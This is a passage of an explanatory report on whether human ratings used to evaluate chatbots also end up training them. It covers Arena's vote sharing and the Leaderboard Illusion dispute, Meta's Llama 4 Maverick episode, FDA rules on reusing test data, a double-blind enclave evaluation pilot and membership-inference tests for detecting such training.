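Arena publishes some of its votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) describes a public file of 1.8 million votes that lists the two models, the winner, the time and a coded identifier for the voter. Anyone can compute a ranking from it, but it contains no prompts or answers, so it is of little use for training a chatbot. Other releases include the prompts and answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one with about 136,000 votes from 2025. Each vote in it with a clear winner can be used directly as a training pair for a reward model.

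Arena also gives data directly to developers. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May, a developer who tested an unreleased model could receive up to 20 percent of the votes. Developers "who wish to improve their models" could also ask for early access to data. LMArena told new visitors in an introduction that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release.

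A company that uses these votes to choose or train a model can claim at most level 2 separation for them, though votes that arrive after a model is final can still be at level 4 for that model.

### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies benefited far more from Arena than everyone else. They used about 2 million battles from several sources and audited 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they had an interest in the result.

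"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8 percent, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9 percent. These estimates are based on how often each developer's models appeared in battles, so they measure access to data, not its use in training.

Several practices contributed to the gap. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of a day's battles, while a model from Reka, a small startup, never took part in more than 3.3 percent. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20 percent of the data on that model. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation, retiring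 one model while the mix of prompts was changing altered the ranking of the others.

The most controversial finding was that developers could privately test several unnamed variants of a model, see their scores and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives inconsistent estimates of how much a lab gains by testing several variants of a model. One passage reports that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points to the best score, and another that testing 10 adds about 100. Both figures come from simulations. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model on Arena itself. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097,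 with nine models between them.

### What training on Arena data did

To see how useful the Arena data was for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with identical settings, each on about 166,000 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples came from a collection covering instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

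They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o, the autorater, compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
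| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and almost three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30 percent of Arena data. This is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with prompts like Arena's. It's weaker evidence for Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are specific to Arena. A chatbot could become much better at conversation without learning any of the facts that MMLU tests. Some of the gain might also have come from any large set of ordinary chats, since the other training data leaned toward specific tasks.

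ArenaHard is also only a proxy for human votes. Its ranking of models has a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's, but it may still mismeasure the gain from training on Arena data. For example, the autorater may score the style of the new answers higher than voters would. The copies also learned by imitating example answers, so the experiment can't show how much a reward model trained on votes would add.

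Repeated prompts may explain a small part of such gains on Arena itself. In a sample of nearly 200,000 conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9 percent counting near-copies. LMArena has said that models find it "impossible" to plan for each month's prompts because about 70 percent are fresh, but that leaves about 30 percent that aren't.

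### Arena's reply

Arena answered the paper claim by claim in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim | Arena's reply | Current state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models get little of the data | They get 40.9 percent if the count includes models such as Llama and Gemma | Mostly settled: the paper's figures for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6 percent |
| Private testing can add 100 points | It adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and new votes remove the gain | Arena is roughly right about luck, but not all of the gain is luck |
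| Identical copies get different scores | The difference is within the margin of error | Settled: both statements are true |
| Large companies get special treatment | Anyone can test variants if Arena has capacity, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | Open: smaller developers may not have known |
| The testing policy was unstated | Arena had published it in March 2024 | Partly settled |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112 percent | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has no human votes | Arena is right, but the effect on real votes is still unknown |
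| Large companies' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them | The facts are agreed, but not whether this is fair |

A rough calculation supports Arena's position on luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts this excess at 32 to 56 points, but it uses a sample of only 4,676 battles, so its scores are much noisier than those on the live ranking.

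However, Singh and colleagues' simulation also included real differences between variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation did not separate these differences from luck, and that helping to find the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". That is a good answer if the variant with the most votes is also the most useful. If it won because voters liked its style, similar visitors would favor it again in new votes.

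Both sides are partly right about the testing policy. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, publicly described "preview testing" with developers. But in its reply to the paper, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests it hadn't made this clear before.

Arena didn't dispute the number of Meta's variants. It confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. It also agreed to publish a list of retired models and to mark some scores as provisional. It did not adopt two of the paper's main recommendations: publishing the scores of all private variants and setting a strict limit on their number, such as three at a time.

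### Llama 4 Maverick

In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi, Meta announced in April 2025 that an "experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it in second place, but Meta released a different version for download.

Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came 32nd, behind several models that were months old (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

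Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

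The gap of 30 places suggests that tuning a model for human preference can greatly change its rank. These accounts don't show whether Meta trained the experimental version on Arena's votes or on ratings from its own raters.

Longer answers and heavier formatting seem to explain only part of the gap. When Arena's ranking is adjusted for such features, an option Arena calls style control, the experimental version falls only from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Voters may have liked its tone, which this adjustment would miss, or its answers may have been better.

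### What Arena changed, and what it sells

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes rules against a repeat of the Maverick episode. A developer who wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the models differ. Arena also marks the score of every privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In 2025, it did this only when more than ten models had been tested in parallel.

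Arena's commitments on data have become vaguer. In May 2025, it limited what it shared from private tests to 20 percent of the votes, and promised to publish all the votes behind its ranking from July. Neither commitment appears in the 2026 policy. Arena now says it releases "a fraction" of its data and shares conversations from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models". Outsiders no longer have a figure to check, though this doesn't prove that developers get more data than before or that the public gets less.

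Developers can also pay for feedback. In September 2025, Arena launched a service that offers detailed results and "representative samples of feedback data" (LMArena, *AI Evaluations*). By June 2026, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

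Arena's customers therefore include companies that it ranks. It promises to use the same method for every public model regardless of commercial interest, and these sources contain no evidence that it has broken that promise. Even without favoritism, a customer could rise in the ranking by training on the feedback it bought. Arena has also used more than 5 million votes to train Max, its service that chooses a model to answer each prompt, according to Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*.

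### Is training on votes cheating or improvement?

Arena's best defense is that training on votes makes a model better. If votes express what users want, developers should learn from them. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when its data helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Arena's rules allow this training, and Arena supplies data for it. Whether the training improves a model depends on how well the votes represent what users need.

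Some evidence suggests that voters reward substance. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much voters valued different features of an answer. Accuracy mattered most, but style mattered too. However, another AI model judged the accuracy and may have made some of the same mistakes as the voters.

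The same study found that users' tastes differ widely, which makes it harder to generalize about what "users" want. For 53 percent of users, the best single model was not the overall favorite. Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers. When the system used only the prompt, its predicted win rate against the overall favorite was 54 percent. Using the user's tastes as well raised that to 65 percent, even though the models it chose had lower average benchmark scores. A chatbot trained on everyone's pooled votes learns mostly what suits the average voter.

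Arena's voters aren't typical users either. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the prompts in the 2025 release concerned programming and AI, and that model rankings changed with the topic. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", but voters still picked a winner in 79 percent of those battles. Some of these choices were probably random and others may reflect a preference for a friendly tone, so they are poor evidence of usefulness.

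People also vote right after reading, often before they could know whether the advice works. OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update showed that users can reward flattery in the same way. The Maverick episode also casts doubt on whether votes fully capture what users want. Meta released a version that voters liked less than the experimental one, probably because the experimental version was worse at something that Meta cared about and voters didn't notice.

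A better experiment could separate improvement from overfitting. A developer would train one copy of a model on Arena votes and another on the same number of votes from people who don't use Arena, keeping everything else equal. It would then compare the copies using new Arena votes, blind votes by other people on their own tasks, and measured results, such as whether the code runs or the facts are correct.

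| Arena-trained copy does better with Arena voters | With other people | In measured results | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Real improvement |
| Yes | Yes | No | More pleasing answers that aren't more useful |
| Yes | No | No | Overfitting to Arena |

Singh and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used no human votes and had no comparison with chats from elsewhere. The result might also differ by task, since usefulness may mostly mean pleasing the reader when the request is for a poem, but clearly doesn't when the question is about a drug dose.

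Even if training on votes improves models, unequal access makes the ranking unfair. Suppose two chatbots are equally useful to most people, but one wins 60 percent of their Arena battles because its developer had ten times as much Arena data. A customer who chooses by rank would pay for an advantage that exists only on Arena. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed releasing all the data. He argued that this would make the ranking fairer and force people to ask whether they care who is at the top. Every developer could then train on the same votes, though large companies could still afford to make more use of them.

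## How do developers and evaluators try to keep the two apart, and where does it break down?

Developers and evaluators have good ways to keep test prompts secret, but few ways to stop test results from shaping the next model. The strictest methods are the limits a US regulator recommends on reusing test data for medical software, and a 2026 pilot in which outsiders tested a Google model without showing Google their prompts. Both still let a company learn from its results, and companies have strong reasons to do so.

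### Hiding prompts from the people who build the model

Meta used this method for Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024. Human raters compared the largest model's answers with those of competitors such as GPT-4. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's modeling teams had no access to the prompts, "to prevent accidental contamination or overfitting on the test set".

Hiding prompts is easy, because a company only has to restrict some files and put someone else in charge of them. This stops engineers from copying test prompts into the training data or writing examples to match them, but it doesn't hide the results. Meta calculated a separate win rate for each capability, and Llama 3 lost to GPT-4 on prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. A team that learns this can add training data in those languages without seeing the prompts.

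Google describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. According to its first Gemini report, republished by HackerNoon, it runs development evaluations throughout training for "hill-climbing", or raising scores step by step. A group outside the development team runs separate assurance evaluations to inform release decisions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google holds out the individual prompts from these tests but gives developers "high-level findings". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, describes much the same approach to red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful answers. These are mainly safety tests, so they are weak evidence of how Google handles ratings of Gemini's helpfulness.

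High-level findings can reveal a lot if developers receive them often. Suppose a company tests ten versions on the same 1,000 hidden prompts. If developers learn only whether each version passed, they get 10 bits of information. Under the limit given earlier for pass/fail results, the final score is then at most 7 points too high, with 95 percent confidence. If they learn whether each version passed in each of ten categories, they get 100 bits and the limit rises to 19 points. These are worst cases, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also warns that aggregate feedback leaks information when it is repeatedly used to guide selection or decide when to stop. The paper describes a system that similarly limits what AI agents can see of the test data while they propose changes.

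### New raters, new ratings and single-use tests

A company can hire one group of raters for training and another for evaluation, so the model can't gain from learning the habits of the individuals who will judge it. The company must then recruit a second group, which is hardest when the work needs scarce experts. The method fails if both groups have the same tastes, as they may if they follow the same guidelines.

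Outside firms can supply separate raters. Prolific, a company that sells human data for research and AI development, ranks chatbots using blind ratings from a representative sample of people, according to VentureBeat. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) warns of risks when private data companies run hidden evaluations with their own prompts and expert annotators. For example, a company could sell a developer training data from the same annotators who later judge its model. Selling data and ranking chatbots doesn't mean Prolific has done this, but readers of its ranking can't rule it out.

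Collecting fresh ratings for each release removes the luck in old votes, and the new votes can't already be in the model's training data. The main drawbacks are that it costs more money and makes scores harder to compare across releases. Google says in *Gemini 2.5* that its constantly changing datasets make it difficult to compare model families strictly. It also warns that scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash are not directly comparable with those on earlier model cards. A company can make the scores comparable by having the new raters judge the old model too, but this requires more ratings.

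An evaluator can go further and use each prompt only once. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has more than 24,000 prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark and has released 1,200 of them as a demonstration set. At 1,000 prompts per test, a stock of 24,000 would last 24 tests. With single use, a later model can't learn the exact prompts in its test by training on those from an earlier one, but it can still learn the general type of question.

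Even the first use of a prompt can expose it, because an evaluator who tests a proprietary model over the internet has to send the prompts to the developer's computers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI and not on the fully held-out ones.

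### Filters and marker strings

Developers also search their training data for test items and remove them. Arena describes two common methods, both of which it considers inadequate. One looks for runs of words that also appear in the test. The other turns each text into a list of numbers, much as RankEmbed does, and looks for lists that are close together.

A filter that searches for long runs of shared words would miss paraphrases such as "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" and "Boiled eggs: how many days can I store them?", which have almost no wording in common. A similarity search might find the match, but a filter loose enough to catch every paraphrase would also delete many ordinary questions about storing eggs. Filters help even less with ratings, because they can find a test prompt but not a preference for short answers spread across 100,000 votes.

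Filters also can't stop an AI agent from finding answers online during the test, as Han, Mankikar and colleagues point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Outsiders often can't tell how well a filter worked. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that the developers of only 9 of 32 models had published enough information to judge how much the training data overlapped with public tests.

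A marker string is a unique random code that the creator of a test puts in every test file, so that developers can discard any document containing it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers look for the code and every copy includes it. Someone who pastes just the question into an online forum omits the code. A company could mark its own rating records in the same way, but the marker is lost when an engineer extracts only the prompts, answers and votes to train a reward model.

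### The FDA's rules for reusing test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more detailed rules for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans, such as polyps in the colon. Companies test this software in studies where doctors read scans with its help. Suitable scans are hard to acquire, so companies want to reuse them. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is nonbinding, warns that reusing scans may cause both the doctors and the software to become "tuned to the test data".

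The FDA's advice depends on what has changed since the last test. If the company has changed only the kind of mark the software displays, without further training, testing with new doctors who don't know the earlier results may be enough. If the company has retrained the software, or the software is new, the FDA encourages using newly acquired scans.

A company that still wants to reuse scans should show that reusing them doesn't introduce unreasonable bias. The FDA recommends an audit trail and six controls, all of which have a fairly close equivalent for chatbot ratings.

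| FDA control | Equivalent for chatbot ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Choose cases at random from a larger database that grows over time | Choose prompts at random from a growing pool |
| Retire scans made with outdated equipment or methods | Retire prompts that no longer resemble what users ask |
| Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used | Limit the uses of each prompt, and of stored ratings that check autoraters |
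| Keep a firewall that lets only the assessment team see the data, and give others only summary results | Hide prompts, answers and individual ratings from developers |
| Log who accessed the data, the test conditions and the summary results | Keep the same log, including tests of versions never released |
| Use new doctors in each study | Use new raters in each test |

The audit trail should show that test scans didn't leak into the training data and that the company had finalized the software before the test. It should also show how often the company tested other versions on the same scans, including tests whose results it never reported to the FDA. A similar log for Arena would have revealed Meta's private variants without an outside investigation.

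The FDA also asks companies to report results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose a chatbot company draws 1,000 prompts at random from a pool of 10,000 for each release and collects new votes on the answers. About 100 prompts from the first test will reappear in the second. If the new version wins 62 percent of comparisons on those and 57 percent on the other 900, developers may have tuned it to the old prompts. But the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a single gap of this size could easily be luck, while similar gaps in five releases would be hard to explain that way.

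The firewall is also useful for ratings, but developers still learn the summary results and can use them to choose between versions, so the firewall does not meet level 3. The FDA's limits on reuse make this selection less harmful but do not prevent it.

Medical tests can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the opinions of the doctors in the study, such as a biopsy showing whether a patient has a disease. When doctors have to determine the correct diagnosis instead, the FDA says they should not also provide the readings used to test the software. Most chatbot ratings have no independent check like a biopsy, because they judge responses to requests such as "make this email friendlier".

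Companies also have some reason to follow the FDA's advice because they submit their test results to the agency. AI evaluation has weaker counterparts, such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format in which evaluators describe how they protect, refresh and give access to held-out items. An evaluator could fill in the card honestly and still protect the items poorly.

### How the double-blind pilot worked

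Most outside evaluators have to rely on a promise that their evaluation data has been kept out of training. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial models, describes two rounds of automated checks to remove personal details from 199 workbooks. But it relies on the vendor's confirmation that none of the workbooks had entered an AI model's training data.

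In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test that relied less on promises. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator usually hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its model weights, the parameters that make up the model, but neither did so in the pilot.

| Organization | What it held or did |
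| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Held the weights and code of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| MLCommons | Supplied unused prompts from AILuminate |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing | Encrypted those prompts, ran the first test and evaluated the answers |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a second test with its own secret prompts |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | Supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the test |

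The two sides met in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report that AVERI staff helped write, give the general procedure:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code.
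2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed list of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side shares a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
5. Both upload their real code and data, and may black out secret parts of the code.
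6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding numbers, which can't send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

The signed list in step 3 contains hashes, short codes calculated from the software that change if anyone alters the software. The chip signs them with a secret key that only a genuine chip of that type can have. Each side can then compare the hashes with those of the software it expects. A match proves which software is running, but people still have to check that it is safe. The protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user.

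AVERI's test used prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The second test covered harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and that the evaluators never saw the weights. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety.

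The pilot fell short of the full procedure. Google's model needed proprietary code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build uses private keys. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report, so Google was the company under test, the cloud provider and part of the verification. If the uninspected code had sent the prompts out, Google could have read them without the chip makers' help. There is no sign that this happened, and cheating in a public demonstration would have been very risky. But the pilot protects better against accidental leaks than against a developer determined to cheat.

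The enclave adds less than 5 percent to the computing work, according to an NVIDIA figure that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that such methods also needed significant efficiency improvements before they could handle frontier models. The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial with GPT-2 and five questions, but it still used a small model on a single chip. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of chips.

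### What the pilot doesn't cover

The enclave can't control how people use the results after it releases them. If Google learns about the score or the failures, it can use them to build the next Gemini, even though the prompts remain secret.

Encryption also can't protect prompts from the people who rate the answers. In the first test, only AVERI staff rated the answers. A large rating project might show the prompts to thousands of contractors, and any of them could remember or copy a prompt and use it in work for another client.

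The biggest gap is in ratings that a developer commissions itself. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google had 189 educators act out learning situations with pairs of AI models, including its own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then 206 experts judged which model better supported learning. An enclave could have hidden the competitors' weights from Google, but Google ran the study, so no outside evaluator could withhold the judgments. No outside evaluator withholds the ratings that Google buys from GlobalLogic either. To get similar protection, a developer would have to let an outside evaluator withhold the ratings, and would lose the detailed feedback it paid for.

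### Why companies are tempted to reuse ratings

The simplest reason to reuse evaluation ratings for training is cost. Bucknall and colleagues note that human-feedback data can be costly to assemble. Google ran 124,942 side-by-side search experiments in 2023. If each covered 300 searches and raters spent five minutes on each search, the work took about 3.1 million hours and would cost about $44 million at $14 an hour. The true figure could be very different, because pay and working time vary. A company that already has millions of ratings can train on them without paying raters again.

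Ratings are also some of the best data on what users want. Ordinary web text shows how people write, but a rating shows which of two answers to the same request someone preferred. Companies value ratings enough to train on them. Google trains RankEmbed on scores that it also uses to measure search quality, and OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks both as a reward and in a pre-launch test. A company that keeps its experts' judgments out of training has to train on something less useful or buy a second set.

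Even a company that can afford two sets will want to fix the problems its tests reveal. Google gave the findings from Gemini 2.5's assurance evaluations to the teams deploying the models, who used them to plan protections such as safety filters. Google's guidance for other developers describes feeding high-level findings from such tests back into training to help fix problems. This is sensible, because a company that found its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice would be wrong to hide that from the people who could correct it.

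Someone also has to read the failed answers to check whether the test was right. When Google's automated safety tests suggested that Gemini 3.5 Flash had become worse in some areas, staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the apparent declines were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. A separate team can review the answers and give developers only a summary, but the developers will still fix the exact fault that the test detects.

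High scores also have commercial value. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on tests such as ARC-AGI. Strict separation tends to lower a company's published score because it removes the gains from tuning to the test. The company also pays more for its evaluation, and if customers can't tell which scores came from separate ratings, it looks worse than a less careful competitor.

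## Can an outsider tell from the finished model whether ratings were used?

An outsider usually can't tell from a finished chatbot whether its developer used particular ratings. The available tests can work well if the developer trained the chatbot directly on raters' choices, but they do little better than guessing if the ratings went through a reward model. No test can detect ratings used only for selection. So customers can't rely on these tests to tell which company was more careful.

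### How membership inference works

Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using only the models' outputs. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and knowing that someone's record was among them could by itself reveal private information.

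The simplest way to test whether a language model was trained on a text is to measure the probability the model assigns to it. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. The tester picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For an accusation against a company, the number of training records detected when false alarms are rare matters more, but many studies don't report it.

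### Why ratings leave a fainter trace than text

If the developer trains the chatbot on the record about hard-boiled eggs with direct preference optimization, training raises the probability of the short answer relative to the one that opens with a compliment. This can leave a trace in the chatbot's probabilities for those two answers. If the developer uses a reward model instead, the chatbot learns only from scores for its own answers, so it may never process either of those answers or the vote.

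Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared the two methods. They used pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more user votes counts as better, and pairs of texts based on IMDB film reviews, where the more positive text counts as better. Their score for a whole record is

P(A)/P₀(A) − P(B)/P₀(B)

The score is the ratio P/P₀ for the preferred answer, A, minus the same ratio for the other answer, B. P is the trained model's probability for an answer, and P₀ is the probability under an earlier version of the model. If training raises the probability of A from 0.002 to 0.003 and lowers that of B from 0.001 to 0.0004, the score is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. For a record that wasn't used in training, both ratios might stay near 1, which would put the score near 0.

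| Model and data | AUC with direct preference optimization | AUC with a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Individual records were almost undetectable when training used a reward model. They were also hard to detect after direct training when the task was easy for the model. Mistral identified the preferred text in IMDB pairs more than 90 percent of the time after a fifth of its first pass through the data. A model that learns the general rule so quickly can do well without learning individual records, so votes that follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for short answers, may be especially hard to trace.

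The test also needs an earlier version of the model or a closely related model. A related model of a different size worked nearly as well on Stack Exchange, but outsiders have no such access for closed models like ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues call it optimistic to assume this access and treat their results as a practical upper limit.

### Tests for contamination during reinforcement learning

Newer studies mostly examine reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. They face a similar obstacle, because the algorithm rewards the model's own successful answers instead of training it to repeat a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that older tests were close to guessing here. Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency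 of this training to lock a model into one way of solving a problem:

1. The tester asks the model to solve a problem and records how uncertain the model is at each word.
2. The tester shows the model its own answer and asks for a different solution.
3. The tester compares the two sequences of uncertainty and multiplies their similarity by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's.
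4. A high score suggests that the model has trained on the problem, because it couldn't leave its first path.

If the similarity is 0.9 and the answers are 200 and 250 words long, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Two of the four test sets had only 30 problems, and an AUC of 0.72 on a set that small has a standard error of about 0.09. On a chatbot trained on preference data, the AUC was 0.62 with both a standard reward model and direct preference optimization. This is some evidence that a trace of the data can remain even when training uses a reward model, but the test would still rank a used record below an unused one 38 percent of the time. The test also examines only the prompt, so a positive result could mean that the company reused the prompt with different ratings.

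Two other tests need more access. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with its version before reinforcement learning, measuring how much more often it solves each problem and how far its word probabilities have moved. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model's internal representation of a problem changes when the tester blanks out key information or rewords the problem.

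| Test | AUC | Used records detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.71 to 0.84 | 7 to 15% | 0.1% |
| Gwak and colleagues, best model | 0.80 | 46% | 5% |
| Gwak and colleagues, worst model | 0.54 | 4% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues have the most impressive results because they drew used and unused problems from the same collection. However, their breakdown by type of problem covers only about 500 problems, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 precisely. Their test's accuracy was close to guessing on problems the model could solve before training. The test also needs a program that can check answers, so they write that it doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences.

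A trace of training can be visible in an average but hard to find in single records. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on 640 prompts, 64 of which were test problems. After training, the model solved 17.0 percent of those 64 problems and 8.8 percent of 64 similar problems held out of training. The gap before training was 0.9 points. Even so, the training left little signal that tests based on probabilities could use.

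### Why a positive result can mislead

Gwak and colleagues took the used problems from each model's training data and the unused ones from a 2026 mathematics contest. This guarantees that the models hadn't trained on the unused problems, but the two groups also differ in date and source. The older problems may also have appeared in the ordinary web text the models trained on. On the model where the new test did best, a simple probability test scored an AUC of 0.73, even though reinforcement learning should leave little for such a test to detect. Some of the new test's apparent success may therefore come from distinguishing old problems from new ones.

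Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) say in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that many published tests have this flaw. Their main objection is that outsiders can't measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a company used a record. That would require training the same chatbot many times without the disputed record and testing each copy, but outsiders don't have the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model costs far too much. Testing other unused records isn't a substitute, because the chatbot may treat the disputed record unusually for reasons unrelated to training on it.

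Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also often raise false alarms on unused records that closely resemble used ones. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result in court and the company responding by showing how often the test fails on such near-copies. This is a serious problem for ratings, because raters might prefer a short answer to a wordy one on a household question in thousands of records.

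Pooling many records makes a faint trace easier to detect, but it also magnifies these errors. Suppose a reward model leaves a trace detectable with an AUC of 0.52, and the scores are normally distributed. With about 3,600 used and 3,600 unused ratings, the two groups' average scores would differ by about three standard errors. A slight difference in topic between the groups could produce the same result.

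A fair comparison requires a random split made in advance. A contractor could collect 10,000 ratings, deliver a random half to the company and withhold the rest. If the chatbot later behaved very differently on the two halves, chance or differences in topic probably wouldn't explain it. But the contractor would have to be willing to test its own client, and an outsider can't create the split afterward.

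### Planted records

A planted record contains random content that a model could hardly know without training on it. Zhang and colleagues show that this solves the problem of false alarms. For ratings, their method could work like this:

1. A contractor writes 1,000 random codes and draws one by lottery.
2. It puts that code into the text of one record and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. Once the chatbot is finished, an auditor measures the probability the chatbot gives to each code in the same position.
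4. The auditor counts the record as used if its code is among the k most probable.

If the record played no part in training, the real code is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. Treating a rank in the top k of 1,000 codes as evidence of training therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most k/1,000, or 1 percent for the top ten. The test doesn't require retraining the chatbot. Planting several records gives stronger evidence. If five records have separately drawn codes and none was used in training, the chance that all five real codes rank in the top tenth is at most 1 in 100,000.

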